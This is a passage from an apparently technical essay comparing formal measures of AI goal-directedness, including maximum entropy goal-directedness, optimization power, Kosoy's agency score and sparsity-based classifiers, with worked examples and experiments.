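This equals 0.8 when $e^{2\beta} = 4$, or β = ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing gives $\ln \frac12 = -0.69$, so the score is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum, 0.69 nats or exactly one bit, because with an infinite β the goal predicts every move with certainty. (That β and the maximum score are both ln 2 is a coincidence. The paper also labels the best-fitting policy "0.8", which is its success rate. Its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.)

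In the two-part code, 0.19 nats is the average saving in corrections per run. Over 25 runs, the saving totals 4.8 nats, or odds of about 120 to 1 over random guessing. The score doesn't count the bits needed to state the goal or β, which the analyst fits to the mouse's behavior afterwards.

### Properties of the score

Multiplying a utility function by two, or adding ten to it, doesn't change which outcomes it ranks higher, so it shouldn't change the score. If β were always 1, doubling the utilities would change it. For the mouse that always finds the cheese, the average log probability would be −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2. For the 80% mouse, the doubled utilities would give worse predictions than random guessing. MEG avoids this by fitting β. If the utilities double, the best β halves and the predicted policy stays the same.

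MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score also stays the same when the multiplier is negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. They argue that doing consistently badly is no more likely to be an accident than doing consistently well. Anyone who disagrees can negate the score of a policy that does worse than random.

The score can't be negative, because the uniform policy is always one of the candidates. Its upper bound is the sum of $\ln |D|$ over all decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only best or only worst policy for the goal. Ties between equally good actions reduce the score. Longer tasks allow higher scores, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

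A system also scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. If its decisions don't affect the utility, all policies have the same expected utility, and the most random policy with that expected utility is the uniform one.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about intermediate goals. Let $Z$ be a set of variables that lies between the decisions and a target $T$, such that someone who knows $Z$ would learn nothing more about $T$ from the decisions. Then

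$$\mathrm{MEG}_T \le \mathrm{MEG}_Z,$$

where each side allows any utility function over the variables named. The proof gives each value of $Z$ the expected utility it leads to, $U_Z(z) = \sum_t P(t \mid z)\, U_T(t)$. Every policy then has the same expected utility under $U_Z$ as under $U_T$, so the same maximum entropy policies are available for predicting the system.

Evaluators don't have to wait for distant results, because a system that pursues something next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow, provided that "tomorrow" includes everything through which its actions can affect next week. However, the score can't show whether a system values something for its own sake or as a means. For example, if later play in a chess game depends only on the position after the first ten moves, then some utility function over those positions must predict the ten moves at least as well as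 the goal of winning does. That function might have to give the chances of winning from an enormous number of positions, whereas "win" is very short. A penalty for description length would favor the goal of winning, but MEG doesn't include one.

### Computing the score

The algorithms apply to *Markov decision processes*, in which a system sees the current state, acts and may receive a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The value of an action now depends on what the system will do later, so the calculation works backward from the last step. There, the value $Q$ of an action is its expected utility. At earlier steps,

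$$Q_t(d \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_{d'} e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(d' \mid s')}\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. As β grows, the logarithmic term approaches the value of the best next action. The policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_t}$. MacDermott and colleagues prove that this is the only maximum entropy policy at its level of expected utility, so finding the best level amounts to finding the best β.

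Gradient ascent finds β. The slope of the predictive score with respect to β is the real system's expected utility minus that of the soft-optimal model. For the 80% mouse, at β = 0 the model moves at random and earns 0 on average, while the mouse earns 0.6, so β should increase. Their expected utilities are equal at β = ln 2. The score has a single peak, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one. If the system is perfectly optimal, β grows without limit and the score approaches its upper limit without reaching it.

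When the utility function is unknown, the score is the highest that any function in a given family achieves. MacDermott and colleagues represent the family with a neural network and adjust its parameters along with β. Roughly, each adjustment raises the utility of states that the real system visits more often than the model does. This search can get stuck at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the best score in the family.

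Both algorithms require running other policies in the system's environment. Recorded behavior can stand in for the real policy, but it doesn't show what would have happened under the soft-optimal policies. MacDermott and colleagues expect that the calculation may also be intractable in large environments.

### Two experiments in CliffWorld

They tested the algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square farther up than its chosen action would take it. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They scored each policy against this reward and against a utility function over states, represented by a network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

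In the first experiment, the policies were epsilon-greedy, with ε from 0.1 to 0.9. The appendix gives these scores, in nats:

| ε | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Fitted utility function | 26.1 | 17.4 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

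Both scores fall toward zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should, but the gap between them is surprisingly large. At ε = 0.1 the agent takes the best move for the reward at least nine times in ten, yet the fitted function saves more than ten times as many nats as the reward itself. This is probably because the epsilon-greedy agent sometimes steps toward the cliff, a serious mistake that a soft-optimal policy would rarely make. A few such steps force β down, and a low β predicts the good moves badly too. The network can avoid this by fitting a utility function that penalizes the cliff less. A system can therefore score low for a known goal because its errors don't fit the soft-optimal model, even if it pursues the goal quite reliably.

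In the second experiment, the policies were optimal and the goal region was 1 to 4 squares long, running along the top row and down the last column.

| Goal squares | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Fitted utility function | 34.3 ± 2.6 | 32.1 ± 0.5 | 33.6 ± 0.5 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the true reward decreases as the task gets easier. They reason that when many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. In their figures, the score falls up to three squares but rises again at four. With one square, the fitted function scores below the true reward on average, which can happen when a search finds only a lower bound.

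The fitted score stays high for larger regions because the optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the reward for which the policy is optimal. With four squares, the difference is 16.5 nats per episode. A length penalty would reduce this advantage but might not remove it. A table with a 2-bit utility for each of the 40 squares takes 80 bits, or 55 nats, and the better predictions would save more than that within four episodes.

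### A rule that predicts the mouse as well

Suppose the mouse finds the cheese by smell. The rule "follow the smell 80% of the time" would describe its behavior without naming a goal. The rule gives every move the same probability as the goal with β = ln 2, so it also saves 0.19 nats per run. More runs could not distinguish the two descriptions, because they make identical predictions.

The lopsided mouse always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. Its success rate is still 80%, so its MEG is still 0.19. A rule with a separate success rate for each side saves 0.36 nats per run, nearly twice as much as the goal does. MEG doesn't reflect this difference because MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal only with random guessing.

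No description predicts a policy's behavior better on average than a complete table of the policy's own action probabilities, which is a mechanistic description. A goal can therefore at best match the table's predictive fit. But the goal may be much shorter than the table, and so may predict well before anyone has seen enough behavior to fill the table in.

For the 80% mouse, the two descriptions are too close in length to decide between them. Choosing between "get the cheese" and "avoid the cheese" takes 1 bit. A table that gives the usual move for each smell takes 2 bits, one for each side. Both descriptions also need a number, either β or 80%. The goal description is therefore 1 bit shorter, which gives it odds of two to one, provided that the map of the grid adds no bits. If the language already has expressions for "toward the smell" and "away from the smell", choosing between them also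 takes 1 bit, and the two descriptions tie.

MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complex utility functions as one way to rule out goals tailored to a system's exact behavior, but they prefer to leave the system's actions out of the target variables. Both remedies restrict the goals, but neither adds a mechanistic description to compare them with.

### Which variables to measure

The score depends heavily on which variables the analyst includes in the diagram, even when the behavior is the same. Suppose the 80% mouse always goes where it smells cheese, but the smell is misleading one time in five. If the diagram connects the mouse's move directly to the position of the cheese, the score is 0.19. If it also includes the smell, the score is 0.69, because the mouse always follows the smell and doing so is the only best policy.

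Tom Everitt, who helped devise MEG, and other colleagues later argued in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) that such measures don't separate a system's goal-directedness from its capabilities. In this example, a score of 0.19 could come from a mouse with a poor sense of smell or from one that doesn't care much about cheese. Including the smell separates these cases, but only if the analyst can observe what the mouse smells.

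A system can get the highest possible score just because the target includes its own actions. Suppose the target for a language model is the prompt plus the text it writes, and each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) has a utility equal to the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. With β = 1, the soft-optimal policy is the model itself. If there are 50,000 possible tokens, the baseline is 10.8 nats per token. If the model's tokens take 2 nats each to encode on average, it scores 8.8 nats per token, regardless of the text's content. The score measures only how predictable the text is, which is why MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on its own output would not be very insightful.

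A system may pursue something that isn't among the chosen variables, and its score will then be misleadingly low. A yes-or-no target can also hide differences that a more detailed one would show. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and say that a low score doesn't show that a system lacks goals. They also warn that the score applies only to the situations in which the analyst measured it.

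Even estimating a language model agent's policy takes care. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that once the model had written out its reasoning, the probability of its chosen action was close to 1. They judged that this probability was a poor measure of the agent's uncertainty, so they counted its actions over repeated runs instead. The choice would have a large effect on MEG, because probabilities taken after the reasoning would make nearly every agent look deterministic and so raise the highest score it could reach.

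MacDermott and colleagues hoped next to let the utility function take a network's hidden states as input. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did something similar with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved around a grid with a key and a locked door. They computed the utility of each state as a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, and fitted the weights so that a soft-optimal policy would predict the model's moves. On held-out data, the fitted policy predicted 29.2% of the moves the model made without reasoning and 45.2% of those it made after reasoning. Random guessing among four moves would get 25%. These accuracies can't be converted into MEG, which also depends on the probability the policy assigns to each move.

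### No cheese, black holes and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize the measure using variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good at getting it. They argue that random wandering therefore looks the same as pursuing cheese, and that the definition is too permissive. But the formula gives every policy in that grid a score of zero. They reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. That is true, but a score of zero means that the goal doesn't help predict any of them. With a length penalty, the goal would do worse than the uniform baseline, because stating it would take extra bits without shortening the description of the behavior.

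The example does reveal a gap, but not the one the paper describes. A hungry mouse might systematically search every corridor because it wrongly expects cheese, yet its score for getting cheese would still be zero. To capture this behavior, an analyst would have to account for the mouse's expectations or use a target such as "corridors searched".

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem about goals a system can't affect might cover this case, but say it depends on how one formalizes the choices, since different moves could lead to different states with the same utility. However the choices are formalized, the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility, which is true if utility depends only on ending up in the black hole. If utility also depends on the route,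 a mouse that always goes left can get a positive score, but for a different goal. A length penalty would again count against the goal of reaching the black hole. It could also count against a goal about the route, because "go left" is a very short mechanistic description.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and all three goals could lead to the same moves in every test. MEG then gives them the same score. A length penalty breaks the tie in favor of the goal that is shortest to state, but which goal is shortest depends on the language used to describe them, and the mouse's actual goal may be a longer one. New tests can help separate the goals. Suppose the mouse chooses between cheddar and gouda ten times and takes the cheddar every time. Under the goal "any cheese", the two are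 equally likely, so encoding each choice takes 1 bit, while under "cheddar" it takes almost none. The more specific goal is worth stating if the extra detail takes less than about 10 bits. Without a penalty, adding more specific goals to the family can never lower the best score and may raise it, as the narrower goal region did in CliffWorld.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that move at the same time, each observing the other's decision. Each decision then causes the other, but the arrows in a causal Bayesian network can't form a loop. Part of this problem comes from the setup, since two simultaneous moves can't both be responses to each other. If each mouse instead responds to the other's previous move, the loop disappears, and an analyst can treat one mouse as part of the other's environment and calculate a score as before.

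This no longer works if one mouse changes its strategy in response to what it expects the other to do. MEG requires the expected utility of policies that the first mouse never followed, and the second mouse might have acted differently under each of them. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially. A length penalty doesn't make this calculation easier. It could even favor a mechanistic description, which may be able to predict the first mouse's actions from what it has just seen, without working out what either mouse would do under other strategies.

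They doubt that looking inside a system would solve these problems. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and gave the raw weights to a second classifier, which did no better than chance at identifying which task each network was trained on. This failure doesn't show that the weights lacked the information. A linear network computes weighted sums of its inputs, so multiplying its layers together shows how it separates the two classes.

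Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any score reflects the fit between a system and the analyst's model of it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that, for nearly all systems, whether a system meaningfully has a goal depends on an arbitrary reference point. The example of the mouse with the unreliable nose supports both arguments, since its score is 0.19 or 0.69 depending on the diagram. However, analysts who agree on the diagram and the family of utility functions will all get the same score from the definition, and they can check it against new runs.

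## Scoring a goal by how few policies serve it as well

Success at a goal is impressive only if most other ways of behaving would have done worse. This suggests counting the policies that would serve the goal at least as well as the system's own policy. The score is minus the logarithm of their share, less the bits needed to state the goal. For a system with policy $\pi$ and a goal with utility function $U$,

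$$\text{score} = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\big[\pi' \text{ serves } U \text{ at least as well as } \pi\big] - K(U).$$

Here ξ is a probability distribution over policies. If ξ is uniform, the probability is the share of policies that do as well. $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest statement of the goal on the reference machine.

### Optimization power

The first term comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008). A system's optimization power is calculated by ranking all possible outcomes by the system's preferences and finding the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Minus the base-2 logarithm of that share is the optimization power in bits. If one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good, the system's optimization power is 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky also applied the idea to plans, using the share of all possible plans whose expected utility is at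 least as high. A policy is a plan that covers every situation.

The system's preferences are usually unknown, and any outcome fits a preference for exactly that outcome. Yudkowsky therefore counts the total length of the description, which must get shorter when it includes what the system wants and how powerful it is. There must also be no better description that doesn't mention optimization. If a coin always lands heads, "it wants to land heads" adds nothing to "it always lands heads". Yudkowsky expected goals to describe a system better than mechanisms do when people can disturb it so much that they can't predict its next steps, but can still predict where it will end up.

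The coin shows why the second condition matters. Only about one in a billion sequences of 30 flips is all heads, so a uniform count gives the goal "as many heads as possible" a score of 30 bits, and the goal takes very few bits to state. The score is high because the count leaves out the mechanistic description, which is equally short.

### Sixteen decisions

Suppose a system makes 16 yes-or-no decisions, so there are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possible policies. For a certain goal, each decision has one right answer, and the system gets them all right. Only one of the 65,536 policies does this well, which gives $\log_2 65{,}536 = 16$ bits. If the goal takes 10 bits to state, the score is $16 - 10 = 6$ bits. A goal that just lists the 16 decisions takes 16 bits to state, so it scores zero.

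Mistakes lower the score quickly:

| Right answers | Policies that do at least as well | Bits | Score for a 10-bit goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 6 |
| 15 | 17 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| 14 | 137 | 8.9 | −1.1 |
| 12 | 2,517 | 4.7 | −5.3 |

These scores are savings in code length. Listing the decisions takes 16 bits. If the system made one mistake, a sender could state the goal in 10 bits and then use 4.1 bits to pick out the system's policy from the 17 that do at least as well. The total is 14.1 bits, a saving of 1.9. The score leaves out the bits needed to tell the receiver how many answers were right, which could add up to 4.1 more.

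A high score is unlikely to arise by luck, even if the analyst picks the goal after seeing the decisions. To score at least $s$ on a goal that takes $K$ bits to state, a policy must be in the top $2^{-(K+s)}$ of all policies. By Kraft's inequality, $2^{-K}$ summed over all goals is at most 1, so the chance that a random policy scores at least $s$ on any goal is at most $2^{-s}$, or one in 64 for a score of 6.

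This score is not the probability that the system has the goal. One reader of Yudkowsky's post compared optimization power to a p-value, because it counts better outcomes that didn't happen. If every optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good.

### Hard work

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, developed the full score. She started from the idea that a goal should be much simpler than the policy it explains. Length alone is a poor measure of this simplicity, because "the best policy for this goal in this environment" is a complete description of a policy and is barely longer than the goal and the environment together. For example, a short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, so by length alone a perfect chess policy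 is hardly more complex than the rules of chess and the goal of winning.

Kosoy's first version therefore required a policy to do computational "hard work". It represents the policy as a program that writes out a circuit, which then chooses the actions, and it tracks five quantities:

- the length of the program
- the size of the circuit, which stands for computing time
- the memory the circuit needs
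- the time the program takes to write the circuit
- the memory the program needs to do so

For a learned system, the circuit's time and memory correspond to the resources needed to run it, and the program's time and memory to those needed to train it. Kosoy defines the complexity $C$ as a weighted sum of the five quantities, using the logarithms of the two times. Because of the logarithm, searching through $2^n$ possibilities adds about as much to $C$ as storing an $n$-bit answer.

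A policy then has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there is a utility function $U$ and a belief about the environment, ζ, such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well satisfies

$$C(\pi') \ge C(U) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + g.$$

The middle term measures how far ζ departs from a default belief, $\zeta_0$, that favors simple environments. A reward for following the system's exact policy is about as complex as the policy itself, so it gives a $g$ near zero, as the list of 16 decisions does.

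Kosoy later corrected the claim that the definition needs limits on computation. An unbounded version, which uses only the length $K$, also works if the default belief is the *Solomonoff prior*, a mixture of all computable environments that gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The mixture itself is not computable, so "the best policy for this goal" no longer corresponds to any program, let alone a short one.

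### The exact formulas

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, set out the unbounded version as

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi':\, \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M \pi'}[U] \,\ge\, \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M \pi}[U]} K(\pi') - K(U,M)\Big).$$

$M$ is a universal programming language, and $\zeta_M$ is the Solomonoff prior written in it, which represents the system's beliefs. The value of each pair of a goal and a language is the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π, minus the bits needed to state the pair. The score is the highest value of any pair.

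A variant replaces the simplest policy with a distribution over policies:

$$g'(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\Big(\log \frac{1}{\Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M \pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M \pi}[U]\big]} - K(U,M)\Big).$$

This is the counting score from the start of the section, with the system's beliefs added to the goal. Here ξ is a Solomonoff prior over policies, so a policy whose shortest program has $n$ bits gets a weight of about $2^{-n}$. The probability includes the weight of the simplest policy that does as well, and other policies can only add to it, so $g'$ never exceeds $g$ by more than a constant. Whether the two always agree up to a constant is an open problem.

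A computable policy's score $g$ can't exceed the length of its own description, because the policy itself is one of those that do at least as well as it does. Kosoy therefore suggests thinking of $g$ as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. The score is infinite for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which maximizes expected utility under the Solomonoff prior and is uncomputable. Changing the reference machine changes $g$ by at most a constant.

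A reader of Kosoy's article objected that some very capable agents may score low. A program that approximates AIXI needs only a goal, a general search algorithm and a number that sets how long to search. Even an enormous number can have a short description, so the program may be hardly longer than the goal. Kosoy agreed, and said she expects the unbounded version to be only a toy model and a realistic one to have to count computation. AlphaGo's policy network has the same problem. An exhaustive search would play Go at least as well and takes far fewer bits to describe, so the network's millions of weights add little to its score unless the measure also counts the computation the search needs.

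### The choice of distribution

*How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that "a million random tries" in Yudkowsky's measure has no exact meaning until someone specifies how to make the tries. In the coin example, the goal scores 30 bits if the tries are uniform. If ξ instead favors short programs and "always heads" takes 5 bits, at least one try in 32 produces all heads. The goal then scores at most 5 bits, and stating it would probably take at least that many.

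*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), an earlier article on the theory behind Kosoy's agenda, includes the first term of the score for a given goal and suggests a simplicity prior for ξ. *PreDCA*, an explanation of an alignment protocol that Kosoy proposed, uses the full score and makes each goal's probability proportional to $2^{\text{score}}$. In the example of the 16 decisions, the 10-bit goal would be 64 times as probable as the list.

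A reader of that explanation pointed out that with a uniform distribution, if a person takes more actions than the number of bits needed to describe their brain, the best-scoring goal may be "act exactly like this brain". Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions by running a 50-bit program, and 900 of them are right for some 10-bit goal. With a uniform ξ, the 10-bit goal scores about 525. "Decide exactly as this program does" takes about 50 bits to state, but only one policy in $2^{1000}$ satisfies it, so it scores about 950. With a ξ that favors short programs, the system's own program has a weight of about $2^{-50}$, so the copying goal scores about zero. The 10-bit goal can score up to 40, depending on how many other short programs serve that goal as well.

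With a simplicity prior ξ, the score compares mechanistic descriptions of the system with and without the goal. Describing the system's policy π with ξ alone takes $-\log_2 \xi(\pi)$ bits. Once the goal is stated, the description only has to single out π among the policies that serve the goal at least as well, which saves exactly the first term of the score. A positive score therefore means that adding the goal shortens the mechanistic description. The goal on its own might still predict the system worse than the mechanism does.

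### What can be computed

A computer can check all 65,536 policies for the 16 decisions in an instant. For larger problems, one can draw policies at random and count how many do as well. But finding one policy that matches a 16-bit result takes about 65,000 draws, and matching a 100-bit result would take too many to be feasible. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody could calculate exact optimization power for most real problems.

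No algorithm can compute Kosoy's unbounded scores in general. Finding a short policy that serves a goal just as well gives an upper bound on that goal's score, but no general method can rule out an even shorter one. It is therefore much easier to show that a goal has a low score than a high one. The search also covers every computable utility function and every universal language.

### Policies that suit many reward functions

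Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that is easier to compute. They ask whether a policy is well modeled as near-optimal for many *sparse* reward functions, which reward only a few states or transitions and are therefore simple to specify. They compare three ways of generating a policy:

- *Uniform policy sampling* (UPS) picks a policy at random.
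- *Uniform reward sampling* (URS) gives every transition a random reward between −1 and 1, then picks a policy that is optimal or nearly so.
- *Uniform sparsity sampling* (USS) does the same but rewards only some of the transitions.

The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi_0$ is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods, for example

$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \mathrm{URS})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \mathrm{UPS})} = \frac{p}{1-p},$$

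where $p$ is the probability that URS produced the policy if each method was equally likely to be used. Xu and Rivera estimate $p$ by training a classifier on policies from both methods. If it returns 0.8, $G$ is 4, or 2 bits in favor of the reward-based description over the uniform baseline. The test by Orseau and colleagues is similar, but its device mixture could learn regularities that a uniform choice of policies lacks.

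This ratio can give a completely different result from Kosoy's score. If the 16 decisions are independent and each answer gets a random reward, every policy is equally likely to be the best. $G$ is then 1, or zero bits, for every policy, including the one that scored 6 above.

The ratio becomes informative when actions have lasting consequences. For example, an agent might live in two rooms, with random rewards for staying in each room and for moving each way between them, and care about the distant future almost as much as the present. Staying in whichever room it starts in is almost never the best policy, because the agent would do better to go to the room with the higher reward for staying, so this policy's $G$ is close to zero. Settling in a given room is best for about 35% of reward functions, and moving back and forth forever is best for about 29%. UPS gives each of the four policies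 a probability of 25%, so $G$ is about 1.4 for settling in either room and 1.2 for moving back and forth.

### Experiments with mazes of states and a taxi

Xu and Rivera first generated 10,000 small decision problems with 10 states and 4 actions. Every action was deterministic, and each state had an action that kept the system in that state. They found the optimal policy for half of the problems and chose random policies for the other half. The best clue for telling optimal policies from random ones was whether a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it kept within reach. Optimal policies stayed in the same state less and kept more states within reach, as one would expect from the two rooms. Combining clues raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and a small neural network did little better than logistic regression.

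With the same clues, the classifiers couldn't reliably separate sparse from dense rewards. The structure of the problems also mattered, since a classifier has little to detect when the results of actions are random. In Xu and Rivera's environments of this kind, 10,000 reward functions gave a roughly uniform spread of optimal policies, and the most common one appeared at most three times.

They then used Taxi, a game in which a taxi delivers a passenger, with 500 states and 6 actions. They trained 50 policies on rewards in every state and 50 on rewards in only 1% of states. Classifiers learned to separate the two groups with a test loss below 0.2, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

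Further tests suggested that the classifiers had learned something other than goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in policies trained on the normal game, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings stayed about the same. They then reversed every action, swapping north for south, east for west, and picking up for dropping off, so that the taxi drove the wrong way everywhere. The ratings still didn't change. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring something like how often a policy stays put, and they describe the Taxi results as inconclusive.

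### Sparse training in a language model

For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced rewards with training losses. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They trained one version on its errors on every token (dense) and others on their errors on only one or ten random tokens in each text (sparse). They then trained a classifier to tell dense from sparse training using the models' internal activations.

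The classifier also worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of math problems. It rated one-token models as the sparsest, then ten-token models, then dense ones, and it was more than 70% accurate for dense training. It also labeled a model trained with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's choices between answers, as sparse with about 66% accuracy. Xu and Rivera regard that result as tentative. They tested only one type of model, and they warn that the classifier may have picked up quirks of the fine-tuning process.

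A more basic problem is that sparse and dense training have the same goal here. Over many draws, the average error on one randomly chosen token equals the average error on all tokens. Both versions therefore train the model to predict the same text, but the sparse one gives a noisier signal. A classifier that separates them can detect how a model was trained without detecting any difference in its goal.

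Xu and Rivera propose training future classifiers on models with more varied datasets, training methods and settings, and using interpretability tools to read the models' activations. They would also like to define rewards over human concepts instead of raw states, and possibly replace sparsity with a measure of compressibility. They suggest that developers could eventually include goal-directedness in their evaluations of potentially dangerous models. The main obstacle they identify is that, outside toy examples, nobody has a set of systems whose goal-directedness is already known, so it is hard to check a classifier's ratings.

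## The length of a mechanistic description

A goal attribution can give a shorter code than a mechanistic description because it predicts behavior well, or because the mechanistic description was a poor one. MEG compares goals only with random guessing, and the 2018 test used a table of 24 contexts. Stronger alternatives are listed here, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Mechanistic description | What its length counts | What it predicts |
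|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | One action for each situation | Only the situations in the table |
| Short-memory context model | One action, or a set of probabilities, for each recent context | Any situation with a familiar recent context |
| Learned imitator | Its weights, or its errors while it learns | Situations similar to those it learned from |
| Short program | The program text, in a given language | Any situation the program accepts as input |
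| Account of internal circuits | The relevant parts of the network and their connections | Outputs, internal states and the effects of removing parts |

On the 30 by 30 grid, a lookup table with one move for each cell takes 1,800 bits. If one of four target cells lights up and the system goes there, the table needs an entry for each combination of position and lit cell, which takes 7,200 bits, and it still can't predict the system's moves on a new map. The goal description "go to the lit cell" stays the same length however large the grid is.

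A context model that remembers only the last move takes 8 bits, as in the 25-move example. One that remembers three moves takes 128 bits, and one that remembers five takes 2,048. These models still make predictions on a new map because their contexts don't include positions, but they can't represent anything that depends on events further back than their memory.

### Listing the weights

A neural network's weights predict its behavior as well as anything can, but they make a very long description. Twenty billion parameters at about four bits each take about 80 billion bits, while a goal stated in a 100-character sentence takes about 800 bits.

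Suppose such a model moves around a grid, choosing among four directions. Even if the weights predicted every move with certainty and the goal did no better than random guessing, the goal would need only 2 more bits per move. Its total would stay lower than that of the weights for about 40 billion moves. The uniform baseline's total would be slightly lower still, since the baseline takes no bits to state. So a goal can have a lower total than the weights and still have no predictive value.

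Most of those bits have nothing to do with the grid, because the same weights also determine how the model translates French and writes code. A mechanistic description has to leave those bits out to be a useful rival to the goal attribution. That means either learning the behavior in question from scratch or identifying the parts of the network that produce it.

### Prequential coding

A learned imitator is a second network trained to predict the system's actions. It can also have millions of weights, but a prequential code counts only its prediction errors as it learns. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the principle to Dawid (1984), with refinements from Rissanen. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network, and both train on each action once the sender has encoded it, so their networks stay identical. If $p_i$ is the predictor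 learned from the first $i-1$ actions, the total is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the situation and $y_i$ the action.

Retraining after every action would take far too long, so researchers usually retrain only at certain points and keep the network fixed in between. Blier and Ollivier did this in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Given the images, they encoded all the labels in 4.10 kilobits, about 2% of what guessing would take. The network that achieved this classified 99.5% of the test images correctly.

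The total consists of what the final network still fails to predict and the extra bits used in learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the extra bits as the area under the learning curve above the final loss, and uses them to estimate the length of the trained network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the same estimate by subtraction but calls it crude and not rigorous. Yang and colleagues later proved that the extra bits, called the prequential regret, are an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights. In their theorem, weights have a short description if the training procedure is likely to produce them from the given inputs, however many numbers they contain.

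An imitator can eventually compress a system's moves better than a goal does. Suppose an imitator averages 0.8 bits per move over its first 1,000 moves and then levels off at 0.3. Its code for those first moves is 800 bits long, and 500 of those bits are due to learning. A goal that takes 50 bits to state and leaves 0.5 bits per move to correct has a shorter total, 550 bits. But the imitator uses 0.2 fewer bits than the goal on every later move, so its total becomes the shorter one after 2,250 moves. The goal would regain its early lead each time the system moved to an environment where the imitator had to start learning over.

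An analyst who infers the goal from the same record should also have to predict each block with the goal inferred from earlier blocks. Otherwise the goal attribution benefits from hindsight, which could make the comparison unfair. The comparison could also be unfair because the prequential code leaves out the bits needed to describe the network's architecture and training procedure. If the imitator starts from a pretrained language model, the code leaves out that model's weights too, because the sender and receiver already share them.

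### Predicting behavior with short programs

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, tested programs as descriptions of behavior. They argue that much everyday behavior follows scripts. For example, to predict what someone stepping into a crosswalk will do, an observer needs to know how people cross streets, but not where that person is going.

The ROTE method shows a language model a record of an agent's observations and actions, and asks it for up to 30 short Python programs that could have produced the actions. A program can keep an internal state, such as "moving left until the next wall". For each program, ROTE assigns a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ to the action that the program predicts and divides the remaining $\varepsilon$ among the other actions. It then uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they predict the record, replaces very poor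 ones, and predicts the next action by a weighted vote.

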